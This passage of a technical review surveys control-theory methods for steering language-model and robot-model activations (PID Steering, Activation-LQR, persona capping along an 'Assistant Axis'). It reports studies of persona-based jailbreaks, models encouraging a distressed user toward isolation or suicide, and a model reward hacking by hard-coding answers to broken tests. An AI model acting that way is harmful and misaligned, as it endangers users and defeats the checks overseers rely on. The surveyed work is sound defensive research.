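Let e(k) be the error in a readout at layer k, meaning its distance from the setpoint. A proportional controller removes K times the error, where K is the gain. Suppose each layer passes on what is left and adds a disturbance of 0.1:

e(k+1) = (1 − K)e(k) + 0.1

Once the error stops changing, it equals 0.1/K. It settles at 0.2 with K = 0.5 and at 0.1 with K = 1, whatever its starting value. As with the cruise control, this steady-state error remains because the controller makes no correction when the error is zero.

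A higher gain helps only up to a point. Above K = 1, each correction goes past the setpoint and the error changes sign. With K = 1.5, an initial error of 1 becomes −0.4, 0.3, −0.05 and 0.125, and converges to 0.067. At K = 2 the error alternates between 1 and −0.9. Above 2 it grows in magnitude, and with K = 2.5 it becomes −1.4, 2.2 and −3.2 in the first three steps.

An integral term removes the offset. It adds a correction proportional to s(k), the sum of all earlier errors, with its own gain Kᵢ:

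e(k+1) = (1 − K)e(k) − Kᵢs(k) + 0.1

The sum stops changing only when the error is zero, so if this loop settles, it settles at zero error. At that point s equals 0.1/Kᵢ, and the integral term exactly cancels the disturbance.

The drawback is overshoot. With K = 0.5 and Kᵢ = 0.2, an initial error of 1 becomes 0.6, 0.2, −0.12, −0.32 and −0.40 before it starts to return to zero. The sum of past errors grows to 1.8 while the error is positive, but its steady-state value is only 0.5, and only negative errors can reduce it. With Kᵢ = 0.05 the overshoot is less than 0.03. With Kᵢ = 0.01 there is no overshoot, but the error is still 0.09 after 30 layers, and many language models have only a few dozen layers.

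A derivative term adds a correction proportional to the latest change in the error. When the error is falling fast, this term weakens the push before the error reaches zero. In the loop above, a derivative gain of 0.3 reduces the overshoot from 0.40 to 0.37. Engineers call the combination of all three terms a PID controller.

The same terms can work across other steps than layers. Babu and colleagues use setpoint feedback over a robot's time steps, and CLABS, from Eshraghi and colleagues, uses it from token to token, with its running average of past errors in place of the sum. Under a constant error, this average settles at the error itself, so the integral term ends up acting as extra proportional gain. In Eshraghi and colleagues' linear model, the remaining error is

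N/(1 − φ + g(κₚ + κᵢ))

Here φ is the share of a token's readout that carries over to the next token, g is the effect of steering one token on the next, κₚ and κᵢ are the two gains, and N depends on the setpoint and the steering budget. If φ = 0.8, g = 0.5, κₚ = 0.4 and N = 0.15, raising κᵢ from 0 to 4 reduces the error from 0.375 to 0.0625, but no finite gain reduces it to zero.

Eshraghi and colleagues' stability proof covers gains for which φ − gκₚ lies between 0 and 1 and gκᵢ is below (2 − β)(1 + φ − gκₚ)/β, where β sets how fast the average forgets. In the example, where β = 0.2, this condition allows any κᵢ up to 28.8. But the proof also assumes that the steering probability stays strictly between 0 and 1, and gains that large would often push it to 0 or 1.

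### The minimal edit as a proportional controller

When a readout is outside its target interval, the minimal edit shifts it by its distance from the nearest bound. The edit is therefore a proportional controller with a gain of one outside the interval and zero inside it.

In the toy model with K = 1, each edit leaves the readout on the bound, the next layer pushes it 0.1 above, and another edit removes the excess. The bound holds after every edit, but over 20 layers the controller makes 20 edits to cancel the same disturbance. If the controller stops before the last layer, the remaining layers can push the readout out of its interval again.

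An integral term would work badly with a target interval. After the readout returned to the interval, the sum of past errors would still be positive, so the controller would keep editing the activations unnecessarily unless it had a rule for resetting the sum.

The edit leaves the readout exactly on the bound, so a slight change at the next token can put it outside again, and the rule may switch on and off repeatedly. This does little harm if the corrections near the bound are small. Suppose each token's readout is 0.9 times the previous one plus 0.6, so that it would settle at 6 without edits, and the upper bound is 5. Once the readout reaches the bound, the minimal edit lowers it from 5.1 to 5 at each token. A cruder rule that subtracts 2 whenever the readout is above 5 would make it drop to about 3, climb back over about ten tokens and drop again.

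The minimal edit can also cause large swings if layers reverse and magnify deviations. For example, if the interval runs from −1 to 1 and every layer multiplies the readout by −3, the minimal edit lowers a readout of 2 to 1. The next layer turns this into −3, which needs an edit of +2 to reach −1, and the layer after that produces 3, which needs an edit of −2. This pattern repeats through the rest of the network. Moving the first readout to 0 would have taken one edit of length 2 and none afterwards.

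Real layers probably don't behave this way along the directions that matter for steering. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, without steering, the difference between wanted and unwanted activations points in roughly the same direction at every layer. The example still shows that the shortest edit at one layer can be a poor choice for the network as a whole.

### PID Steering

For PID Steering, Nguyen and colleagues take the error r(k) to be the wanted-minus-unwanted difference in average activations at layer k. The edit is

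u(k) = Kₚr(k) + Kᵢ(r(0) + … + r(k−1)) + K_d(r(k) − r(k−1))

They point out that several existing methods use only the first term, which makes them proportional controllers. That description fits Mean-AcT, the version of activation transport that only shifts activations, because it can measure r(k) with the edits at earlier layers already in place. It fits activation addition less well, because r(k) comes from the unedited network. An edit at layer 5 therefore doesn't change the vector for layer 6, so there is no feedback.

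To analyze the loop, Nguyen and colleagues approximate each layer by its Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the layer's outputs change with its inputs. Averaging over prompts gives

r(k+1) = A(k)(r(k) − u(k)) + w(k)

where A(k) is the average Jacobian and w(k) is a disturbance. The disturbance covers differences between prompts and the curvature that a linear approximation leaves out. The toy model is the special case in which A is 1 and w is 0.1.

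For proportional control they prove input-to-state stability, which means that the effect of the initial error fades and the remaining error stays within a fixed multiple of the largest disturbance. Let M be the largest factor by which any A(k) can stretch a vector, W the length of the largest disturbance, and q = M|1 − Kₚ|. If q is below 1, then

‖r(k)‖ ≤ qᵏ‖r(0)‖ + W/(1 − q)

At Kₚ = 1 the first term disappears, and the error at each layer is just the latest disturbance. The condition can be strict. For Kₚ = 1 on Gemma-2-2B, Nguyen and colleagues report a stable range for Kᵢ of up to 0.1355. By their formula, M is then about 7.4, so the proof covers proportional gains only from 0.86 to 1.14.

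For the integral term, they state that the loop is stable if q + MKᵢ is below 1, and that the term then cancels every part of a constant disturbance that edits can reach. The proof has a sign error, and once that is corrected, the argument fails for every positive Kᵢ. The condition also does not always ensure stability. If activations are single numbers and every layer multiplies them by −0.5, the gains Kₚ = 1 and Kᵢ = 0.2 meet the condition, with q + MKᵢ = 0.1. But the integral term then pushes the wrong way, and the error grows by about 9% per layer.

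The condition does work when every layer multiplies a single error by the same positive number, as in the toy model. Nguyen and colleagues observe in their analysis of overshoot that layers preserve the sign of the error along its main direction, but their stability result doesn't assume this. The result for the full PID controller relies on the same proof.

They also prove that the derivative term reduces the first overshoot. The proof compares the two controllers at a single step, assuming the same error and sum, although two separate runs would normally have diverged by then.

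The case for the extra terms therefore depends on experiments. In a randomly initialized network with 150 layers and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the component of the error along its original direction settled above zero under proportional control. Adding the integral term brought this component close to zero after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term reduced the overshoot.

Nguyen and colleagues had Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B continue 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead to offensive text. A classifier rated 4.17% of Gemma's continuations toxic without steering, 0.68% with Mean-AcT and 0.51% with the PID version. For Llama, the figures were 5.80%, 1.21% and 0.72%. The improvement over Mean-AcT is about as large as the reported spread between runs, which is 0.2 points on Gemma and 0.4 to 0.5 on Llama. Perplexity rose slightly on Gemma,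 from 6.97 to 7.02, and more on Llama, from 5.71 to 6.08.

Varying the gains on Gemma had the effects that control theory predicts. Toxicity fell sharply as Kᵢ rose from 0 to 0.05 and then levelled off, and a small derivative gain kept performance from dropping at high Kᵢ.

The image experiment used FLUX.1 Schnell, which generates a picture in four steps. Nguyen and colleagues had a language model add "cyberpunk" or "steampunk" details to 2,048 photo captions, then built the edits from the original and modified captions. On 512 other captions, the requested style grew steadily as the steering strength rose from 0 to 1. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the PID version produced more of the style than Mean-AcT at the same strength, but its pictures matched their original captions slightly less well. Part of the difference may come from stronger steering, since the integral term tends to lengthen the edits.

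### Why looking ahead pays

PID control reacts to past errors. It does not model how later layers will change an edit, and modeling this can make the edits much smaller.

Recall the layer that triples a readout of 1, where the result must come back down to 1. Let the controller subtract u₁ before the tripling and u₂ after it. The requirement is then

3(1 − u₁) − u₂ = 1, or 3u₁ + u₂ = 2

This has the same form as the single-layer problem, with (3, 1) in place of the readout weights. The shortest solution is (0.6, 0.2), which lies along (3, 1). Its squared length is 0.4, compared with 4 for correcting only at the second layer. The weights 3 and 1 are the effects per unit of the two edits on the final readout, so the early edit is three times as effective per unit and, in the shortest solution, three times as large.

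Looking ahead helps less when layers shrink deviations. If the readout starts at 6 and the next layer divides it by 3, a single correction after that layer, from 2 to 1, has a squared size of 1. The best pair of edits, 0.3 before the layer and 0.9 after it, has a total squared size of 0.9.

A plan also depends on its prediction of how the layer changes the readout. If the layer actually doubles the readout, the planned edits (0.6, 0.2) produce a readout of 0.6 instead of 1. The controller can limit such errors by measuring the readout again at the second layer and recomputing the second edit.

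### Activation-LQR

Skifstad and colleagues combine planning with measurement. Their method, Activation-LQR or A-LQR, adapts the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard tool of control engineering from around 1960. The regulator assumes linear dynamics and chooses the edits that minimize a weighted sum of squared errors and squared edits. For one error e, the problem is to minimize

Q_T e(T)² + the sum over earlier layers of Qe(k)² + Ru(k)²

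when e(k+1) = A(k)e(k) − u(k). Here Q and Q_T are the penalties on errors, with Q_T for the last layer, and R is the penalty on edits.

The solution is u(k) = K(k)e(k), and the gains come from the Riccati recursion, which works backward from the last layer. Let S(k) be the lowest total cost that one unit of error at layer k can lead to. At the last layer it is Q_T, and at earlier layers

K(k) = A(k)S(k+1)/(S(k+1) + R)

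S(k) = Q + A(k)²S(k+1)R/(S(k+1) + R)

In the tripling example, the readout of 1 is 2/3 above 1/3, the value that would triple to 1. Let R = 1 and Q = 0, so that the final error is the only error penalized. With Q_T = 9, the last gain is 2.7, S before the tripling is 8.1, and the first gain is 8.1/9.1 = 0.89. The edits are 0.593 and 0.198, and the final error is 0.022. With Q_T = 1, the edits are 0.545 and 0.182, and the final error is 0.18. As Q_T grows, the edits approach (0.6, 0.2) and the final error approaches zero but never reaches it.

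For whole activations, A, S and K become square matrices, and the gain is

K(k) = (S(k+1) + R)⁻¹S(k+1)A(k)

Skifstad and colleagues get A(k) by linearizing each layer around the average activation on wanted examples. They compute all the gains in advance and reuse them for every prompt and token.

The feedback signal is a linear readout. At each layer, let v be the direction of length 1 from the average unwanted activation to the average wanted one, and let μ be the distance between those averages. The setpoint for the readout v·z is λμ, where z is the activation of the last token and the user chooses the strength λ. Scaling by μ allows one λ to serve all layers, although activations differ in size from layer to layer. The edit is

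u = (λμ − v·z)Kv

The controller reads the activation entering a layer and adds the edit to the layer's output. If K were the identity matrix, this would be the minimal edit for that setpoint, applied one layer later. K changes the edit's direction and length according to the predicted effect on the remaining layers.

The planning stops at the last layer and doesn't cover the effect of an edit on later tokens.

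### How linear the layers are

The method depends on a linear approximation that stays roughly valid from one prompt to the next. Skifstad and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B by computing 50 Jacobians at each layer, from different prompts, and comparing every pair. They scored each pair from 0 to 1 by how much the strongest output directions overlapped. Across prompts on arbitrary topics, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle layers. For prompts about a single topic, it varied less across layers and was around 0.5 in the middle ones.

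Similar patterns appeared in other models. The overlap was weaker between different kinds of prompts, such as code and Japanese text, but still well above the score for random matrices.

This is decent evidence that a layer tends to produce changes in the same directions whatever the prompt. It is weaker evidence that one set of gains suits all prompts, because the score leaves out the input directions. Two Jacobians that send different inputs to the same output direction would score 1 but need different gains. The score is lowest in the middle layers, where linear readouts often work best.

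Skifstad and colleagues also derive a bound on the tracking error. Let δᵢ be the distance between the actual and the reference activation at layer i. Then

δₖ ≤ ‖Φₖ,₁‖δ₁ + the sum over earlier layers i of ‖Φₖ,ᵢ₊₁‖(‖εᵢ‖ + ½Lᵢδᵢ²)

Φₖ,ⱼ is the product of the matrices A − K from layer j up to layer k − 1, and it measures how much of an error at layer j remains at layer k under control. The term εᵢ arises because the reference is an average over prompts, and the network wouldn't map one layer's average exactly to the next layer's. Lᵢ measures the curvature of layer i. If the products shrink quickly, errors at early layers have little effect on later ones.

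The bound held in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, with Lᵢ estimated from sampled runs. The bound became looser on adversarial prompts and prompts in an unexpected language, but the actual tracking stayed stable.

However, the theorem and the test both concern a controller that corrects the entire deviation from the reference. The controller that steers text corrects only the part along v, so the matrix that governs its errors is A − Kvvᵀ, not A − K. Deviations in other directions may shrink more slowly than the bound implies, or grow.

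### Results and cost

To measure toxicity, Skifstad and colleagues ran five rounds of 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts on each of several models. They also built a simple baseline, Setpoint-PID (S-PID), which uses the same readouts and setpoints as A-LQR but computes each edit by PID control at run time. PID-AcT is the version of Mean-AcT from the PID Steering paper. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations, with perplexity in brackets.

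| Model | Unedited | Mean-AcT | PID-AcT | S-PID | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 (8.95) | 0.50 (8.70) | 0.86 (8.20) | 0.80 (11.68) | 0.18 (12.26) |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 (6.74) | 0.72 (7.92) | 0.70 (7.59) | 0.66 (8.10) | 0.12 (8.35) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26 (8.32) | 0.78 (7.96) | 0.96 (7.92) | 0.20 (8.77) | 0.14 (9.91) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 (8.30) | 3.64 (10.03) | 3.52 (8.99) | 0.60 (8.17) | 0.12 (9.01) |

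A-LQR had the lowest toxicity on all four, usually with some loss of fluency. A toxicity of 0.12% means that 6 of 5,000 continuations were toxic. For each method, Skifstad and colleagues report the least toxic setting among those with acceptable perplexity, which may favor methods with more settings to tune.

The paper describes the improvement as a reduction of about 30 to over 50 times, but its table shows 23 times for Gemma-2-2B, 27 for Qwen-2.5-14B, 17 for Qwen-2.5-32B and 5 for Llama-3.1-70B. On Qwen-2.5-3B, perplexity rose from 8.96 to 22.35.

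The table also weakens the case for PID Steering. PID-AcT did no better than Mean-AcT on Llama-3-8B and slightly worse on both Gemma models, but Nguyen and colleagues had found an advantage for PID Steering on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. On Qwen-2.5-14B neither method reduced toxicity, while S-PID did much better. This suggests that measuring the error at run time can matter more than adding integral and derivative terms to precomputed vectors.

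S-PID and A-LQR share the same setpoints, so comparing them tests planning. In a separate run on highly toxic prompts, S-PID reduced toxicity more than A-LQR at every mild setpoint. With λ = 1 on Gemma-2-2B, for example, 4.5% of S-PID's continuations were toxic, against 12.4% of A-LQR's. At λ = 2, S-PID's text became incoherent on most models, but A-LQR's did not.

But the same λ doesn't mean the same amount of steering, so it is better to compare settings with similar toxicity. Skifstad and colleagues measure quality by the share of word pairs in the text that are distinct, which falls when a model repeats itself. On Llama-3-8B, A-LQR did better on both measures, with 1.3% toxic and a share of 0.55, against 2.7% and 0.54 for S-PID. On Gemma-2-2B, S-PID did better on both, with 0.4% and 0.58 against 1.0% and 0.56 for A-LQR. Planning therefore helped on some models and not on others, a weaker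 result than the tripling example suggested.

A-LQR also raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score rose from 46.2% to 63.6% on Llama-3-8B, where S-PID reached 63.0%, and from 53.2% to 76.3% on Qwen-2.5-14B, where S-PID reached 61.5%. On the Qwen model, accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 78.8% to 71.7%. The directions came from true and false answers in TruthfulQA itself, so some of the gain may not carry over to other questions.

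A further experiment steered toward two topics at once by tracking two setpoints in parallel. As λ rose from 0.5 to 2.5, the share of stories about football rose from 14% to 90%, and the share about churches from 2% to 62%. As with LiSeCo's intervals, the user can strengthen or weaken the effect but can't tell from the setting what the outcome will be.

Computing the Jacobians is the most demanding step, but the designer does it only once. With a memory-saving method, it increased the smaller models' memory use by about 30%. At run time, Llama-3-8B slowed from 47.3 to 33.9 tokens per second, which is 40% more time per token. LiSeCo added 17% on the same model in its own tests, with different code and possibly different hardware.

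Storing the gain matrices for Llama-3-8B takes about 2 gigabytes. That seems avoidable, because the direction v doesn't change at run time. The designer could compute Kv once and store only Kv and v for each layer, a total of about 260,000 numbers. The run-time calculation would then need only a single readout and a scaled vector, as in the minimal edit.

### Penalties and bounds

Skifstad and colleagues criticize both PID Steering, whose offline signals make it open loop in effect, and LiSeCo. They argue that treating the layers as independent introduces approximation error and large disturbances that harm performance. LiSeCo's total edit can be longer than necessary, but its bound has no approximation error, because the controller measures the activation arriving at each layer and solves that layer's problem exactly. Skifstad and colleagues didn't include LiSeCo in their experiments, so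 it is unknown whether its edits are longer in practice than A-LQR's.

LiSeCo enforces a bound and leaves compliant activations alone, whereas A-LQR tracks a setpoint and penalizes the error. With A-LQR, the readout can therefore miss the setpoint by an amount that depends on Q and R. A-LQR also edits every activation whose readout isn't exactly at the setpoint, including ones that already comply. By design, it moves an activation that is less toxic than the setpoint back toward toxicity.

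A designer could combine them. Replacing the layers with linear approximations turns the original problem of meeting every layer's bounds with the smallest total edit into a quadratic program. The solution is a combination of the readout weights, each carried back through the layers before it, by the same KKT argument as for several readouts at one layer. With 32 layers and one readout per layer, the solver would find at most 32 multipliers per token, regardless of the activations' dimension. Approximation errors would leave some readouts slightly out of range, and the single-layer rule could then correct those exactly.

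## January 2026: capping activations to keep a chatbot in its Assistant persona

PID Steering and Activation-LQR pull readouts toward a setpoint. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) instead sets a lower bound on how closely a chatbot keeps to the character its developers trained it to play, a broader property than toxicity or language.

A language model first learns to predict text of every kind, including the words of many different characters. Further training teaches it to answer as one helpful and harmless character, the Assistant. Lu and colleagues looked for a direction in activation space along which they could measure distance from this character. They edit activations that fall too far away, a rule they call activation capping. This is the minimal edit for an interval with only a lower bound, although they present it as an adaptation of steering vectors and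 don't mention LiSeCo among related work.

### Finding the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues tested Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They compiled 275 roles, from *editor* and *consultant* to *ghost* and *hive*, with five instructions for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, giving 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer was fully, somewhat or not at all in character. For each role with at least ten suitable answers, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the answers' tokens. They did the same for the default Assistant, using either neutral instructions such as "Respond as yourself" or no instructions.

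They then looked for the directions along which the role averages varied most. The first ran from characters such as *bard* and *ghost* to roles such as *evaluator* and *consultant*, and it ordered the roles similarly in all three models. With each direction scaled so that the roles span 0 to 1, the default Assistant lay 0.03 from one end of the first direction and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end of each of the next nine.

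The Assistant Axis is simpler to compute: at each layer, it is the average default activation minus the average activation over fully role-played characters. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first direction was above 0.71 in every model. The readout is the activation's projection on this axis, and higher values mean more Assistant-like. A minimal edit therefore moves the activation along a difference of averages. In Li and colleagues' truthfulness experiment, shifting activations along that kind of direction changed behavior more than shifting them along a classifier's weights.

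Steering along the axis changed what the models wrote. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it named its developer, but after a push away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. Steering also made versions of Gemma and Llama without the chat training describe themselves more often as helpers, such as therapists and consultants. The axis therefore seems to build on something the models learned before they were trained as assistants.

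### What makes conversations drift

Persona drift is a fall in this readout over a conversation. To measure it, Lu and colleagues had a second model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. They averaged the activations over each reply and projected the result onto the axis. Coding conversations stayed in the Assistant's range, and writing conversations mostly did too. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI drifted out of that range, whichever of three models played the user.

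The readout was lowest after emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own nature or describe its experiences, and requests for a particular author's voice. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept it high. Lu and colleagues could predict much of the variation in a reply's readout from the text of the latest user message alone (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but little of the change since the previous reply (R² of 0.10). This suggests that a controller needs little memory of earlier errors, because the current message largely determines the readout.

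Lu and colleagues put the models into 275 roles, recorded the readout, and then asked harmful questions. Models complied more often when the readout was lower, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, and very rarely complied near the Assistant end. But the readout didn't determine compliance. The *angel* and *demon* roles were about equally far from the Assistant, and models complied more often as the demon.

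### The capping rule

At each capped layer, the controller replaces the activation h with

h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis and τ is the bound. If the readout h·v is at least τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is lower, the rule adds the shortfall along v.

For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and τ = 5. The activation (1, 2) has a readout of 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, so the shortfall is 2.8. The rule adds 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.68, 2.24), and the new activation (2.68, 4.24) has a readout of 5. The activation (5, 4) has a readout of 6.2, which is already above 5, so the rule leaves it unchanged. LiSeCo's formula gives the same minimal edits, because its division by ‖v‖² has no effect when v has length 1.

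If v doesn't have length 1, the rule misses the bound. With v = (3, 4) and the bound scaled up to 25, it would move the readout of (1, 2) from 11 to 361 instead of 25. A difference of averages doesn't normally have length 1. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) measured a length of 23.17 for the English axis in a middle layer of Qwen, so using it unscaled would make each correction more than 500 times too large. *Social Priors* (2026), which applied the published settings for Qwen, specifies a vector of length 1.

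### Choosing the bound from observed readouts

Cheng and Amo Alonso set bounds on a probability, whereas Lu and colleagues took theirs from the readouts of 912,000 answers in which the models played roles, displayed assigned traits or acted as the default Assistant. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as bounds, and the 25th gave the best trade-off between reducing harmful answers and preserving abilities. It is also close to the default Assistant's average readout. Unlike a probability bound, a percentile bound doubles when the length of v doubles, so the rule still edits the same activations.

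Taken literally, the 25th percentile would mean that three quarters of these answers score above the default Assistant's average, which is puzzling if the default Assistant lies near the top of the axis. *Social Priors* describes a vector that points away from the Assistant, so a sign convention may explain the discrepancy. The 25th percentile along that vector is the 75th percentile toward the Assistant, which would make the bound much stricter than "25th percentile" suggests.

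Either way, the bound lies near the middle of the Assistant's normal range. If ordinary answers are spread evenly around their average, about half fall below the bound at any one layer, so many of the edits are probably small corrections to ordinary text. Anthropic, which employs three of the researchers, calls capping a light-touch method that leaves most behavior untouched, and the behavior may indeed change little.

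*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) records a readout while a model describes a concept in coherent English and again while it acts the concept out. It then sets each layer's lower bound midway between the tails of the two distributions.

### Why one layer wasn't enough

Lu and colleagues found that they had to cap several layers at once to get useful effects. They searched over blocks of adjacent layers and settled on layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

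The paper doesn't explain why capping one layer isn't enough. A plausible reason is that each edit changes the activation only along v. The instruction to play a character is still in the prompt, and the activation's other directions may still carry information about the character, so later layers can lower the readout again.

A rule derived one layer at a time doesn't determine which layers to cap or how many, so Lu and colleagues had to find that by trial. As with LiSeCo, the combined edits across the capped layers may also be larger than necessary, and the bounds come from runs without edits.

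### Harmful responses and benchmarks

The main test used 1,100 prompts, covering 44 kinds of harm, that ask a model to adopt a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. Without activation edits, these prompts succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time on the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the harmful questions alone. A language model judged the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 samples.

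Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama and report that it reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%. Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%, which fits the figures in the article *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, where the share of attacks that worked fell from 83% to 41% on Qwen and from 65% to 33% on Llama.

Capping preserved performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, grade-school math and emotional intelligence. Some scores rose, such as Qwen's on math, from 81% to 83%, but gains that small could be noise. Lu and colleagues seem to have chosen the layers and the bound using the same prompts and benchmarks they report results on, which would make those results somewhat better than results on new prompts and benchmarks.

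The researchers also replayed whole conversations with and without capping. In one, a user repeatedly asked Qwen whether it was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but its readout fell as the user kept pushing. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen sided against them and called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Given the same user messages with capping, Qwen discussed AI consciousness in measured terms and nudged the user toward healthier behavior. In two other conversations, users in emotional distress confided in the models. Without capping, the models encouraged them to withdraw from other people, and Llama endorsed one user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, both models suggested contact with others, and Llama recognized the distress.

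These are single cases that Lu and colleagues built to provoke bad behavior. In the capped versions, the later user messages also respond to things the model no longer said. A real user might have reacted differently to the more careful replies.

### Does a cap block legitimate role-play?

The cap could restrict harmless personas, because the readout measures distance from the Assistant, not harm. A bound that excludes a demon persona also excludes an angel. Requests for a particular author's voice lower the readout too, so the cap would often act on ordinary creative writing. None of the four benchmarks measures fiction or role-play.

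The direct evidence is a single conversation about insider trading, in which capped Qwen still took on the role of an information broker but refused the user's unethical requests or suggested ethical alternatives. This is encouraging, but keeping a role's name and setting is easier than writing a convincing character who is unlike the Assistant.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) gives indirect evidence that capping could harm stories and role-play. It breaks activations down into separate features and suppresses them one at a time. Suppressing certain features linked to storytelling made the Assistant appear as a commentator on the story, or gave the Assistant's style and mannerisms to the characters. A cap is a different edit, so this shows only that storytelling and the Assistant can compete inside a model. A proper test would have readers compare stories and role-play written with and without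 the cap, and none of the works discussed here ran one.

### Other languages, training and longer sessions

Lu and colleagues fitted the axis and the bounds in English. Yoo and colleagues repeated the extraction on Qwen in 31 languages, with fewer roles and questions. The other languages' axes had cosines with the English axis ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, compared with 0.969 between two separate English extractions. They also projected each language's average default activation onto the English axis, and only the English one was above the English bound. The published cap would therefore raise the average default activation along this axis in all 30 other languages, and by more in those with less text on the web.

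They didn't test how capping changes the answers in these languages, but they did steer toward the Assistant on harmful role-play prompts in nine languages. Each language's own axis worked slightly better than the English one, but the difference was statistically clear at only one steering strength, where it was 1.8 percentage points. So the English direction seems to transfer better than the English bound for keeping a model in its Assistant persona.

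Capping also failed to undo behavior that came from additional training. *Social Priors* trained versions of Qwen on descriptions of how AI users behave, and all of them moved away from the original model along the Assistant Axis. The published cap did not change how strongly the models endorsed the world described in their training. The drift may have been a side effect of the training, with the new beliefs stored elsewhere.

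Lu and colleagues found coding conversations stable over 15 turns, but *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied real coding sessions of up to thousands of turns. With text from one long session as context, 17 of 23 models became noticeably less Assistant-like in style. For example, they named a favorite programming language when they would normally say they had no preferences. The size of the change depended heavily on which model judged it.

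Ding and colleagues then steered Qwen back along the Assistant Axis by adding a fixed vector at one layer. The readout recovered, but the judged style got slightly worse. Because they steered at only one layer and with a fixed vector, the result doesn't show that a cap over eight layers would fail. In a separate test, a short reminder in the conversation restored the style in nearly all models.

### Capping reward hacking

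Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used the rule against reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it satisfies a test without doing the intended task, for example by hard-coding the answers that a faulty test expects. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with deliberately broken tests, which it could pass only by cheating. They built the readout by comparing activations from reasoning in which the model cheated with activations from reasoning in which it declined to, and set an upper bound on the readout at a single layer.

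Without edits, the model cheated on 27% of the broken problems and solved 75% of the original ones. For this behavior, capping one layer was enough to cut cheating to 3% or less, with no significant loss on the original problems. Meek and colleagues picked the bounds by comparing readouts from cheating with readouts from other reasoning. On questions outside programming, the readouts were distributed differently, and they needed 91 examples to choose new bounds.

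The cap was not the best method. Written instructions against cheating brought the rate to 2%. Meek and colleagues got the strongest result by optimizing a vector to make honest answers more likely and adding it to every reasoning token, whatever the token's readout. Cheating fell to 0%, and the share of original problems solved rose to 82%. They tested only one model, and the optimized vector differed from the averaged one in both its direction and how they applied it. Still, adding a fixed vector in a well-chosen direction did at least as well in this test as an edit that acted only when needed.

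## March to September 2026: robot models

Most earlier experiments steered text, and another model usually judged the result. A robot's behavior is easier to check, because a simulator can measure, for example, whether the arm stayed below 10 cm. In March 2026 Buurmeijer and colleagues applied the minimal edit to vision-language-action models (VLAs). By September other groups had added feedback over time, planning across layers, and readouts that take the robot's next movements into account.

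### How a VLA produces movements

A VLA receives camera images, a written instruction and often measurements of the robot's position. A vision-language model turns these into tokens and processes them in a stack of layers. The VLA usually outputs seven numbers, which specify how far to move the hand along three axes, how far to rotate it about three axes, and whether to open or close the gripper. Many models output a chunk of several such commands at once. The robot carries them out, takes new images and runs the model again.

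There are two common ways to produce these numbers. OpenVLA and π0-FAST generate the commands one token at a time, as a language model generates text. The models π0 and π0.5 add a smaller network called the action expert. It starts from random numbers and refines them over several passes into a chunk of commands, using the vision-language model's activations, a procedure called flow matching.

Buurmeijer and colleagues read and edit activations only in the vision-language part. In π0.5, an edit therefore affects the robot's movement only through the action expert, whose activations the readout doesn't use.

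### One edit for all tokens

Buurmeijer and colleagues borrow two terms from control engineering. A feature ξ, such as the height of the hand, is feature-observable at a layer if some function f recovers it from that layer's activation x, so that f(x) = ξ. It is feature-controllable if some function g can change x so that f(g(x)) lies in the target interval. Their readout f is linear, and their g adds the minimal edit from the 2024 rule.

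With these choices, any readout whose weights aren't all zero is controllable, meaning that some edit puts it in range. The definition doesn't cover how much the edit changes the robot's behavior, which Buurmeijer and colleagues test separately.

Their readout uses the average activation over all n tokens. The 2024 rule gives the change θ that this average needs, but it doesn't determine how to divide the change among the tokens. Any edits u₁, …, uₙ whose average is θ have the same effect on the readout. Buurmeijer and colleagues prove that the total squared length is smallest when every token gets the same vector θ. The proof needs only one identity:

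‖u₁‖² + … + ‖uₙ‖² = n‖θ‖² + ‖u₁ − θ‖² + … + ‖uₙ − θ‖²

The first term on the right is fixed, and the remaining terms are all zero only if every token's edit equals θ.

Suppose there are four tokens and θ has length 1. Adding θ to each token gives a total squared length of 4, while making the whole change on one token takes an edit of length 4, with a squared length of 16. With 500 tokens, the totals are 500 and 250,000. The advantage of spreading the edit depends on squaring the lengths. Without squaring, both options would total 4 with four tokens, and the single-token edit would leave the other three untouched.

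Adding the same vector to every token also preserves the differences between tokens, which matter because different tokens describe different parts of the image. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang edited robot models through sparse autoencoders and found that they had to process each token separately. Averaging the tokens first caused 88% failure, probably because it erased those differences. A shared edit uses the average only to choose the size of the shift.

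### Reading states and movements from four models

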